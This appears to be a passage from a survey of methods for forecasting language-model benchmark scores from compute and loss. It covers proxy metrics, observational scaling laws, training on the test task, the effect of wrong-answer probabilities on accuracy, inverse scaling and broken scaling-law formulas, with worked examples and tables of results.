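Here Q is the pass rate with k attempts, and the last term allows extra attempts to help some models more than others. On HumanEval, −log Q fell more steeply with extra attempts for models trained with more compute. When fitted to models below 6 × 10^21 FLOP with up to 32 attempts, the equation predicted results outside that range with an average error of 2.8 points.

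### Following an expert's solution

A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to many of the right steps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses this idea by giving a model an expert's solution and measuring how well the model's probabilities match each token the expert wrote. One measure is how often the expert's token was among the model's five most probable ones. The researchers combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare ones more weight, to produce 80 proxy metrics. None of these metrics required the model to write an answer.

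They tested the metrics on OLMo-3-7B, the model in the earlier HellaSwag example, and made the same eighteenfold extrapolation for nine more multiple-choice benchmarks. The average error was 2.4 points with the proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss on web text, and 5.5 with compute alone.

The improvement varied by benchmark. The proxy metrics did best on five of the ten, with errors of 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.3 on HellaSwag. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, their error was 6.9 points, while the curve based on compute was almost exactly right. The best metric also differed between tasks. The researchers chose it by testing which one extrapolated best within the early part of training, because choosing the best of the 80 candidates afterwards would have made the method look better than it is.

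Accuracy on harder reasoning problems often stays near chance. On six benchmarks of such problems, the researchers predicted the proxy metrics rather than accuracy over about a fourfold increase in training, with an average error of 3% of each metric's range. They have not shown that these predictions lead to accurate forecasts of the scores. All these results come from successive stages of one model's training, so they do not establish that the same curves connect small models to large ones.

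Developers often only need to know which of two options will do better. The same researchers used the metrics to predict how 25 collections of training text would rank by the benchmark scores of 1-billion-parameter models. Small models with about 1/100,000 of the compute ranked more than 85% of the pairs correctly. Meta also compared options using small models when it chose the mixture of text for Llama 3. Such comparisons can be right even if every predicted score is too high or too low, as long as the errors are similar for both options.

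### How far the tests reach

The table lists the main forecasts. Their errors are not directly comparable because the researchers predicted different quantities on different tasks and extrapolated over different distances.

| Work | Quantity predicted | Largest target | Compute of target relative to models in the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mean log pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems | GPT-4, compute undisclosed | At least 1,000 times | No figure; too optimistic on the easiest group |
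| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Accuracy on ARC Challenge, two-step | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | About 3,800 times for loss, 50 for accuracy | Slight underestimate |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average error rate on 17 tasks, two-step | 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP | About 20 times | Under 1 point |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Accuracy on 8 separate tasks, two-step | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | About 100 times the whole ladder | Under 2 points on four tasks, 6.9 on average on the others |
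| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 benchmarks, direct | About 4 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points on average, 5.6 at worst |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pass-at-k on mathematics problems | 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to about 100 times for one attempt on GSM8K | About 10% of −log(pass-at-k) |
| *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* | Accuracy on 10 benchmarks later in training | One model with 7 billion parameters | About 18 times | 2.4 points on average |

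Only the forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 here concern models at the frontier of their time. They also extrapolated by more than a factor of 100, the standard Stumpf and Porter proposed for power laws. But each forecast covers a single benchmark, and neither developer gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

The studies that publish errors for many tasks used models much smaller than Llama 3's flagship. Bhagia and colleagues' largest target model used about a hundredth of the flagship's compute, and Krajewski and colleagues' used about a thousandth. The flagship dates from July 2024, and later frontier models have probably used more compute, so the gap is likely larger now. A forecaster who applies these laws at the frontier has to assume that they hold across that gap, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*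 found that only a minority of the task laws it examined extrapolated reliably, even at smaller scales.

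## Can one law be fitted to models from many developers?

Most researchers outside AI companies cannot afford to train a series of models, so they have to use models that others have released. A developer usually releases only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable curve. Combining several developers' models gives many more points, but developers get different levels of ability from the same amount of compute. The table gives examples from data collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024).

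| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 5.7 × 10^22 | 25.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Alibaba | 5.8 × 10^22 | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| Falcon-7B | Technology Innovation Institute | 6.3 × 10^22 | 27.8% | 78.1% |
| OPT-66B | Meta | 7.1 × 10^22 | 27.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemma-2B | Google | 7.2 × 10^22 | 41.8% | 71.8% |

On HellaSwag, the five models score within 7 points of each other. But on MMLU, three are close to chance, and another scores more than twice as high as GPT-NeoX with almost the same compute. No single curve of MMLU accuracy against compute could fit all five.

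### Ability as a common scale

Ruan and colleagues proposed an observational scaling law, which is a law fitted to models that others have already trained. They assume that all models share a few underlying abilities, and that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores. They used 77 models from 21 families and eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval.
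2. Reduce the scores to a few numbers per model. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum was roughly an overall average and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. With two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, the total was about 97%.
3. Relate these numbers to compute within each family, with S = θ·log C + ν. S is one of the three ability measures, C is training compute, and θ and ν are constants for that family. For the first measure, the points lay close to a straight line in each family.
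4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the three measures to the score on the target task:

P = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + v

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−P))

The constants w₁, w₂, w₃ and v depend on the task but are the same for every developer. Ruan and colleagues also convert P into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well. Suppose that for Llama 2 models, P is 0 at 10^23 FLOP and rises by 2 with every tenfold increase in compute. Another developer's model with a P of 1 should score 73%, the same as a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23.5 FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10^23. If the other developer's model was trained with only 10^23 FLOP, it used less than a third as much compute as the Llama 2 model.

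The prediction doesn't require the third step, so researchers can include models whose compute is secret, such as GPT-4, as long as they know the models' benchmark scores. But the law therefore predicts one score from other scores. To forecast how a model that does not exist yet will perform, researchers would first have to forecast its abilities from its compute. The third step gives them a line for this only if the same developer has already released several models and keeps its methods much the same. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their law does not directly apply to decisions about how to train a new model.

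### Predictions for stronger models

To test the law, Ruan and colleagues usually fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. They also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Their main examples of emergent abilities were four BIG-Bench tasks identified by Wei and colleagues: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. With so many models, the apparent jumps became smooth but steep curves. The law often predicted where scores would rise using only models that scored slightly above chance, and it was much more accurate than a curve based on compute. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to lower the compute limit for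 models in the fit to a quarter of its usual value, because many models under the usual limit already had nearly perfect scores.

The law was less accurate on transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, a task where Wei had called the bend in the loss hard to predict. It forecast that scores would rise, but the actual curve had a different shape. Ruan and colleagues suggest that none of their eight benchmarks measures the skill this task requires. The method also needs some models that score above chance on the target task. When Ruan and colleagues tried it on a newer set of benchmarks, they left out two on which existing models had made no real progress.

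They also predicted how well models would act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by using software. They used overall scores on two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and left the best 10% of models out of the fit. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's score on both and Claude 2's on AgentBench, although every model in the fit was much weaker. HumanEval, the programming test, had a large weight in both predictions. The accuracy is encouraging, but the test covered very few models. When they left out the best 20% on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

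Outsiders can also use the law to judge whether a technique will still help stronger models. On GSM8K, Ruan and colleagues correctly predicted that the benefit of having a model write out its reasoning would be larger for more capable models. Twelve well-chosen models gave almost the same curves as all 47, so a research group can run a study like this fairly cheaply.

### Why averages are easier to predict

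A simpler approach is to ignore the differences between developers. According to Ruan and colleagues, David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) fits S-shaped curves relating benchmark scores to compute, using public models from different families.

Fitting one law to models from many developers works better for an average over many tasks than for a single task. Ruan and colleagues were surprised that compute alone predicted average scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, reasonably well. They suggest that averaging removes noise. Compute still failed to predict the scores of Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by other models.

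Averaging across tasks cancels errors that are specific to one task, but not errors that all the tasks share. Suppose differences in developers' efficiency produce a typical error of 4 points in the same direction on every task, and each task also has an independent error of about 12 points. The typical error on one task is √(4² + 12²), or 12.6 points. For the average of 20 tasks it is √(4² + 12²/20), or 4.8 points, and adding more tasks can't bring it below 4.

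Tasks also start to improve at different scales, so their average rises more gradually than most of them do. This makes the average easier to extrapolate but hides jumps on individual tasks. If one of 20 tasks jumps from 10% to 70%, the average rises by only 3 points, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise.

### Filling in a table of scores

Predicting scores that nobody has measured yet doesn't require compute data. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that online shops use to recommend products. Its table covers 72 models and 29 tasks, with 44% of the scores missing. From the known scores, the method learns a short list of numbers for each model and each task. It predicts a missing score by multiplying the matching numbers in the model's and task's lists and adding up the results. It can also use other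 information, such as a model's size.

From the scores alone, the method predicted a model's exact rank 45% of the time and came within two places 84% of the time. On another table, with half the scores hidden, the figures were only 10% and 39%. The researchers also found that published scores for the same model on the same task often differ by up to 10 points, because testers use different prompts or versions of the model. Anyone who combines scores from different publications faces the same noise.

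*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) similarly places models' ability and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale, without assuming how ability depends on compute. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, which is useful because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

### Models that have practised for the test

Models trained with equal compute also score differently because some developers prepare their models for the kinds of questions in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or choosing the text by how much it improves benchmark scores. The model need not have seen the actual test questions, and the researchers do not regard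 the practice as cheating.

They compared 56 models trained before or after November 2023, when developers were beginning to describe such practices, using the equation

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N

Here r is chance level, c is the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise, and α is the slope after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher newer models score at equal compute. This difference was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

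The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. Before this training, every Pythia model scored at chance, while Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models seemed far better for their compute. Afterwards, both families and Llama 2 followed nearly the same trend.

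Newer models' advantage on MMLU depended on the question format. Normally the prompt lists all four options and the model picks one. When the researchers instead checked which answer the model rated as the most probable continuation of the question, newer models no longer did significantly better. HellaSwag normally uses this second format, which may help explain why the five models in the first table differ so little on it. When the researchers rewrote HellaSwag in MMLU's format, newer models had a large advantage on it too.

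The conclusion is less certain for GSM8K. Training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems probably teaches models some mathematics as well as familiarity with the test, so it could remove a real difference in ability between older and newer models. Someone who uses a newer model without further training benefits from that difference, whatever caused it.

Training on practice examples also lowered the amount of compute at which abilities seemed to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10^22 FLOP without practice, but at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about a seventeenth as much, after training on 64,000 examples. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then accounted for 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Changing the metric to the Brier score didn't have this effect, since MMLU performance still improved sharply between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.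 This supports Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that the jump on MMLU partly reflects learning to answer multiple-choice questions.

A forecaster could therefore fine-tune small models on a task to see whether they show any sign of an ability. But this requires suitable training data, and the resulting curve describes models specialised for the task. It may not predict when a general-purpose model will acquire the ability without such fine-tuning.

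Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training on the test task may be the main reason some model families seem to use compute more efficiently. If so, Ruan and colleagues' measures of ability partly reflect preparation for the benchmarks, and their law could predict too high a score on a task the model has not trained for.

### What a compute budget can achieve

Instead of correcting for differences in training, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what the best current methods can achieve with a given budget. They look for an upper boundary on the scores of post-trained models and relate it to the compute that went into the original model before post-training. Their curve is

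q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lower limit and y₀ + L is the upper limit. The constants a and β set the curve's position and steepness, and the researchers do not allow β to be negative, so the boundary can never fall as compute increases.

About 98% of models should score on or below the curve. Ordinary curve fitting would pass through the middle of the data, so the researchers use a pinball loss, which penalises each point of error by 0.98 if a model scores above the curve and 0.02 if it scores below. Suppose 2 models out of 100 are above the curve. Raising it by a point would reduce their penalties by 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 and increase the others' by 98 × 0.02 = 1.96, so moving the curve would not improve the fit.

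A curve through the best scores would depend too much on exceptional models. For example, one model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. The 83% score could come from training that targeted the benchmark. The highest score also tends to increase as more people try, even if nobody's methods improve.

The researchers used thousands of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and divided them into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. The table gives their estimates for a budget of 10^24 FLOP.

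| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest problems in MATH | 54% | Moved most |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Stable |
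| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the share of newer models on or below the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is weaker than it sounds. A share of 96% would pass, even though twice as many models as intended would be above the boundary. A boundary at 100% accuracy for every budget would also pass, because the share can't exceed 98% by more than 2 points. The pinball loss, which does penalise a boundary that is too high, also remained steady on the four stable benchmarks.

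Compute improved the predictions modestly. Averaged over the benchmarks and periods, the share of models under the curve was off by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat boundary that ignores compute. The pinball loss was about a fifth lower. Zhang, Jin and colleagues call the relationship between compute and attainable accuracy "nearly deterministic" for the stable tasks, which seems too strong given how well the flat boundary did.

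They also tested another 2,400 open models, some released as late as March 2026. The boundaries from the leaderboard still lay above almost all the best scores, except on MATH Level 5, where newer models exceeded the old boundary mainly at high compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end in mathematics, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of both increases probably came from extra compute, since developers have been training small models on more and more text.

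These results fit the effects of post-training, which raised scores most on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks where the boundary moved. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, models were already close to the boundary before post-training. A developer can therefore trust a forecast more for a knowledge test than for mathematics, where a better training method could soon make it too low.

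Zhang, Jin and colleagues also looked at leading commercial models. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA questions, rose with compute, and the same kind of curve fitted them well. Scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, did not visibly improve with extra compute.

All the tests between periods covered only budgets that appeared in both, so they show whether the boundary stays the same as methods change, but not whether it extends to larger models. The table's budget of 10^24 FLOP is about a fortieth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A developer with a budget larger than any in the data would have to extrapolate the boundary, and these tests don't measure how large the error might be.

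## How often do the fitted laws fail, and why?

Many of the accurate forecasts described so far are for tasks that the researchers had selected. For example, Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over 17 tasks, which they picked from a list of 46 because a small model already did well on them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined the results for all 46 tasks and found that a simple formula closely fitted only 18 of them, or 39%.

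### What the 39% measures

The formula relates a task score to the model's loss on held-out text:

score = a·e^(c·loss) + b

The constants a, b and c differ between tasks. Lourie and colleagues call this a linear law because plotting the score against e^(c·loss), instead of the loss itself, gives a straight line. With invented values of a = 2, b = 0.2 and c = −1, losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 nats give accuracies of 30%, 36% and 47%. Accuracy rises faster and faster as the loss falls, but a forecaster using the transformed graph only has to extend a line.

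The other 28 tasks departed from the formula in five ways:

- On inverse tasks, the score fell as the loss improved.
- On nonmonotonic tasks, the score changed direction.
- On noisy tasks, the score improved, but the points scattered widely around the trend.
- On trendless tasks, the score had no clear relationship to the loss.
- On breakthrough tasks, an S-shaped curve fitted better than a line.

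Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might classify some tasks differently. The 39% also measures how well the formula fits existing models, so it is not a success rate for forecasts.

### Small changes that alter the trend

To compare two collections of training text, a developer needs to measure every model's loss on a third text, called the validation text. Lourie and colleagues show that the choice of validation text can change which collection looks better. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. Both groups' HellaSwag scores followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages.

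Both graphs show the same models and HellaSwag scores, and only the horizontal position of each point differs. A likely reason is that C4 contains little code. A C4 model that predicts code as well as a RedPajama model has probably had much more training, so it is also better at ordinary English.

On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same change reversed the ranking. The RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

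Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both tested. One group was Gadre and colleagues. The other had trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on several collections of text. The groups' tests differed in details such as the wording of the prompt, the number of solved examples and, on some tasks, the number of answer options. Three of the ten tasks illustrate the consequences:

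- MMLU scores rose in both sets of results, but the curves had different shapes and different amounts of noise.
- On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the scores changed direction in one set and followed a clean law in the other.
- On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, one set had no visible trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend appeared in the other set, which covered a wider range.

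The researchers left a test of social common sense out of their analysis because an early version of the testing software had wrong answer keys for it. Anyone who fitted a curve to those scores would have been modelling the software error.

### Does the 39% count against every formula?

The figure is most directly evidence against the linear law. Breakthrough tasks by definition don't fit a line, but they may fit the logistic curve that Meta and Bhagia et al. used. Even then, performance on them may be hard to forecast, because logistic curves that agree on small models can differ widely on large ones.

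Some of the noisy and trendless tasks might also become regular with longer tests or, as on BoolQ, a wider range of losses. Gadre and colleagues trained models with up to about 7 billion parameters, so larger models may still beat chance on tasks where all of theirs did not. Lourie and colleagues themselves say that the laws are unreliable under current practice, and compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned better methods.

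Tasks on which scores fall with scale, or change direction, are a more general problem. A power law, a logistic curve and the direct formula of Krajewski and colleagues can each only rise or only fall, so none of them can fit a score that falls and then rises.

A better formula and a more relevant loss would probably not make every task predictable. Bhagia and colleagues used both and still predicted performance closely on only four of their eight tasks. The 39% figure applies to one formula and one set of models. To find out whether a particular task is predictable, a forecaster has to test it under the conditions in which they will use the law.

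### The role of wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Lourie and colleagues describe the failures without explaining them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one cause for multiple-choice tests by tracing how accuracy is calculated from a model's probabilities.

The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. Exponentiating it gives the probability that the model would continue the question with that answer rather than with any other text. This is often small, because a model could continue with a great many things that are not on the list of options. The tester therefore divides it by the total probability of all the options:

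share of correct option = P(correct) / sum of P(option) over all options

Finally, the answer counts as correct if that option has a larger share than any other.

Only the first two quantities depend on the correct answer alone. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three models of increasing size on one question with two options.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
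| Probability of correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Loss on correct answer (nats) | 3.91 | 3.22 | 2.30 |
| Probability of wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Share of correct answer | 67% | 44% | 71% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Graded as | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

The loss on the correct answer falls steadily. But from the small to the medium model, the probability of the correct answer doubles while that of the wrong answer rises fivefold. The correct answer's share of their combined probability drops from 67% to 44%, so the medium model gets the question wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted this error.

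The Brier score also gets worse, from 0.11 to 0.31, even though it is continuous. It uses the shares, so it depends on the wrong answer as much as accuracy does. Rylan Schaeffer's earlier work on emergence had used the Brier score to smooth out sudden jumps, but a metric that does this can still be hard to predict.

### How much each step weakens the link with compute

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested this on five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. One of their three measures, rank correlation, is 1 if the score always rises with compute and 0 if it tends neither to rise nor to fall.

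On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Converting log-probabilities into probabilities does not change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the options reduced the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting the resulting shares into Brier scores made little difference, while converting them into accuracy weakened the correlations again. The metrics ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that the researchers checked.

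Part of the last drop comes from how rank correlation treats all-or-nothing grades. If the top tenth of a family's models by compute all answer a question correctly and the rest all get it wrong, compute perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but the rank correlation is only about 0.52. This does not affect the earlier fall from 90% to 40%, which happens before the grade becomes all-or-nothing.

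A total score can be predictable even when the correlation on individual questions is weak. If the next model has an independent 60% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, its score will usually be within 3 percentage points of 60%, even though nobody can predict which questions it will get right. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 was close on ARC Challenge itself, although this was easier because the model was near the top of the curve, where scores level off.

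Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong answers do not simply average out. The result on each question depends on whether a particular wrong answer overtakes the correct one, and an average over questions hides this. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.05 on each of two questions and the wrong answer has an average of 0.04. If the wrong answer has 0.04 on both, the model gets both right. If it has 0.01 on one and 0.07 on the other, the model gets only one right, although the average is the same. To calculate accuracy from probabilities, a forecaster would need to know how they vary from question to question.

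In a two-step fit, the second step, from loss to accuracy, tends to be the weaker one. This is partly because a logistic curve fitted to past models reflects the probabilities those models typically gave to wrong answers, but doesn't measure them. The curve will keep working as long as the probabilities of correct and wrong answers keep changing together in the same way.

The researchers suggest predicting the probability of every option, correct or wrong, on every question. The probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rise together as compute increases, perhaps because larger models are better at predicting what kind of text comes next. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has shown that such forecasts would be accurate enough to improve on a simple curve.

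### Scores that fall as models grow

Competition from wrong answers can also make accuracy fall steadily with scale. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Some were private, so contestants could not tailor their questions to them. Of 99 entries, 11 won a prize, all in the lowest category. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

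McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- Larger models remember more text and may repeat it against instructions. Asked to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", they more often preferred "fonder".
- They imitate mistakes that are common in human writing, such as errors in logic.
- They learn an easier task that resembles the real one. If a question asks what a beagle is not, a small model guesses, while a larger one recognises that a beagle is a dog and overlooks the "not".
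- They pick up a misleading pattern from the solved examples in the prompt.

A decline due to the third cause may be temporary. A model that can do neither task guesses, a better one does the wrong task consistently, and a still better one might do the right task. The score would then fall below chance and later recover, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling.

Hindsight Neglect, the task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend, belongs to the fourth group. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. For example, someone with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20 takes the bet and wins. The expected value was a loss of $88, so the right answer is no, even though the person won. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the outcome always matches the expected value in the solved examples in the prompt. The simpler rule that a bet was good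 if it won therefore fits all of those examples.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) gives results for four sizes of PaLM on the contest's tasks. Random guessing would score 50% on each of the four tasks in this table.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Questions with an added "not" | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
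| Choosing useful new information | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Using a redefined word or symbol | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

On Hindsight Neglect, a forecaster with only the two smallest models would have predicted that scores would keep falling. With the third, they would have seen that the trend had reversed, but not whether the largest model would score 50% or 90%. These results were published before GPT-4 was released, so the reversal was already known to be possible. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later tested leading models on the task, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, and most of them had near-perfect scores. These models had also had extensive post-training, so scale alone may not explain their scores.

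A recovery on one task is weak evidence that others will recover. PaLM's score on redefined words and symbols fell with each increase in model size. On questions with an added "not", the largest PaLM model scored higher than the next largest, but still below chance. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the contest's logic task, where most earlier model families had fallen from near 100% to near 0% as size increased. But on the task of changing the end of a well-known phrase, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

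The logic task also shows how a flaw in a test can exaggerate a trend. The correct answer to every question was "yes", so a model that always said "yes" scored 100% and one that always said "no" scored 0%. The collapse that McKenzie and colleagues observed could therefore come from a shift toward answering "no" by default.

Trends can also reverse. In one task, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains an instruction, without obeying the instruction. In every model family, loss on the right answer fell until about 10^21 FLOP and then rose. The smallest models could not repeat text reliably, while the largest followed instructions well enough that they obeyed the one they were supposed to repeat. Someone who had tested only models below 10^21 FLOP would have concluded that larger models do better on this task.

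We can't estimate how common inverse scaling is from the contest, because people were competing to find examples. But Lourie and colleagues also found examples among the 46 ordinary benchmark tasks, which nobody had chosen for showing inverse scaling.

### Formulas with extra bends

One response is to use a formula that can change direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly end to end. With one bend, or break, the equation is

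y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where y is usually an error rate or a loss, and x is compute or another measure of scale. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and b and c₀ describe the curve before the bend. The bend is at scale d, where the slope on a logarithmic graph changes by c₁. The smaller f is, the sharper the bend. Each further bend multiplies the second term by another bracket, with three more constants.

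Caballero, Gupta and colleagues compared the formula with four simpler ones by fitting each to smaller training sets and predicting the results for larger ones. The formula had the lowest error on 69% of 72 image-recognition cases and 75% of 20 language cases. Ten of the language cases were forecasts of loss rather than task scores. The other ten came from BIG-Bench tasks, and the formula was the most accurate in seven of them. But Krajewski and colleagues found no such advantage in their own comparison.

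Caballero, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough bends. It can therefore describe how scores fall and then rise on Hindsight Neglect, but so can many other curves. The version with one bend has six constants, and PaLM's four scores are too few to determine them.

More fundamentally, a fit cannot reveal a bend that does not show in the data. The next table applies the formula to a four-option test. Both columns have a bend at 10^23 FLOP, which is gradual in one (f = 1) and sharp in the other (f = 0.25). The other constants are a = 0, b = 0.75, c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 0.5, and accuracy is 1 − y.

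| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy, gradual bend | Accuracy, sharp bend |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 25.4% | 25.0% |
| 10^22 | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| 10^23 | 47.0% | 31.2% |
| 10^24 | 77.4% | 76.3% |

The two curves end at almost the same score, but they differ at 10^22 FLOP. With the gradual bend, the model there is 3.5 points above chance, which a test of 1,000 questions would probably detect. With the sharp bend, it is only about 0.001 points above chance, and a tester would need about 2 billion questions to reduce the random error to that size.

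Caballero, Gupta and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. The curve bent at about 415 training examples, and they could extrapolate it accurately only if the fit included networks trained on at least 720, even though every point was an average over more than 1,000 networks with different random seeds. In an online comment, Caballero writes that earlier data can reveal a coming bend if it is gradual enough, but only with a very large number of seeds. If the next bend is sharp enough, earlier data do not show when it will come.

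*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several quantities at once, such as parameters, training examples, training steps and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. The paper reports more accurate extrapolation than with earlier formulas, including in a case where several quantities increased tenfold together. The new formula can also represent a setting, such as the learning rate, where increases help up to a point and then do harm.

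They argue that using more relevant predictors never increases the uncertainty about a model's performance. This is true if one already knows how the predictors relate to performance. But a forecaster has to estimate that relationship from a limited number of models, and every additional constant makes the estimate less certain. A formula with more inputs also still needs data that show some sign of the next bend.

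### Replacing the formula with a neural network

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Michael Hu and colleagues, including Lourie and Cho, use a small neural network instead of a formula to predict how language models' scores change during training. They trained the network, which has 19.5 million parameters, on 144 training runs that other researchers had published. The models in those runs had 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and each run included scores on 66 tasks.

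The network makes its forecast from the accuracies measured so far in a model's training, the amount of training between measurements, and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. The individual probabilities contain information that the average loss leaves out.

Hu and colleagues gave the network the first 20% of a new training run and had it predict accuracy over the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws. The table gives the errors on four of the tasks, along with those of a baseline that always predicts the task's average score in the training data.

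| Task | Always predicting the average | Logistic law | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 points | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.3 points | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.9 points | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 points | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, the logistic law was hardly better than predicting the average. The neural network did better in every case in the table, but BoolQ remained hard to predict.

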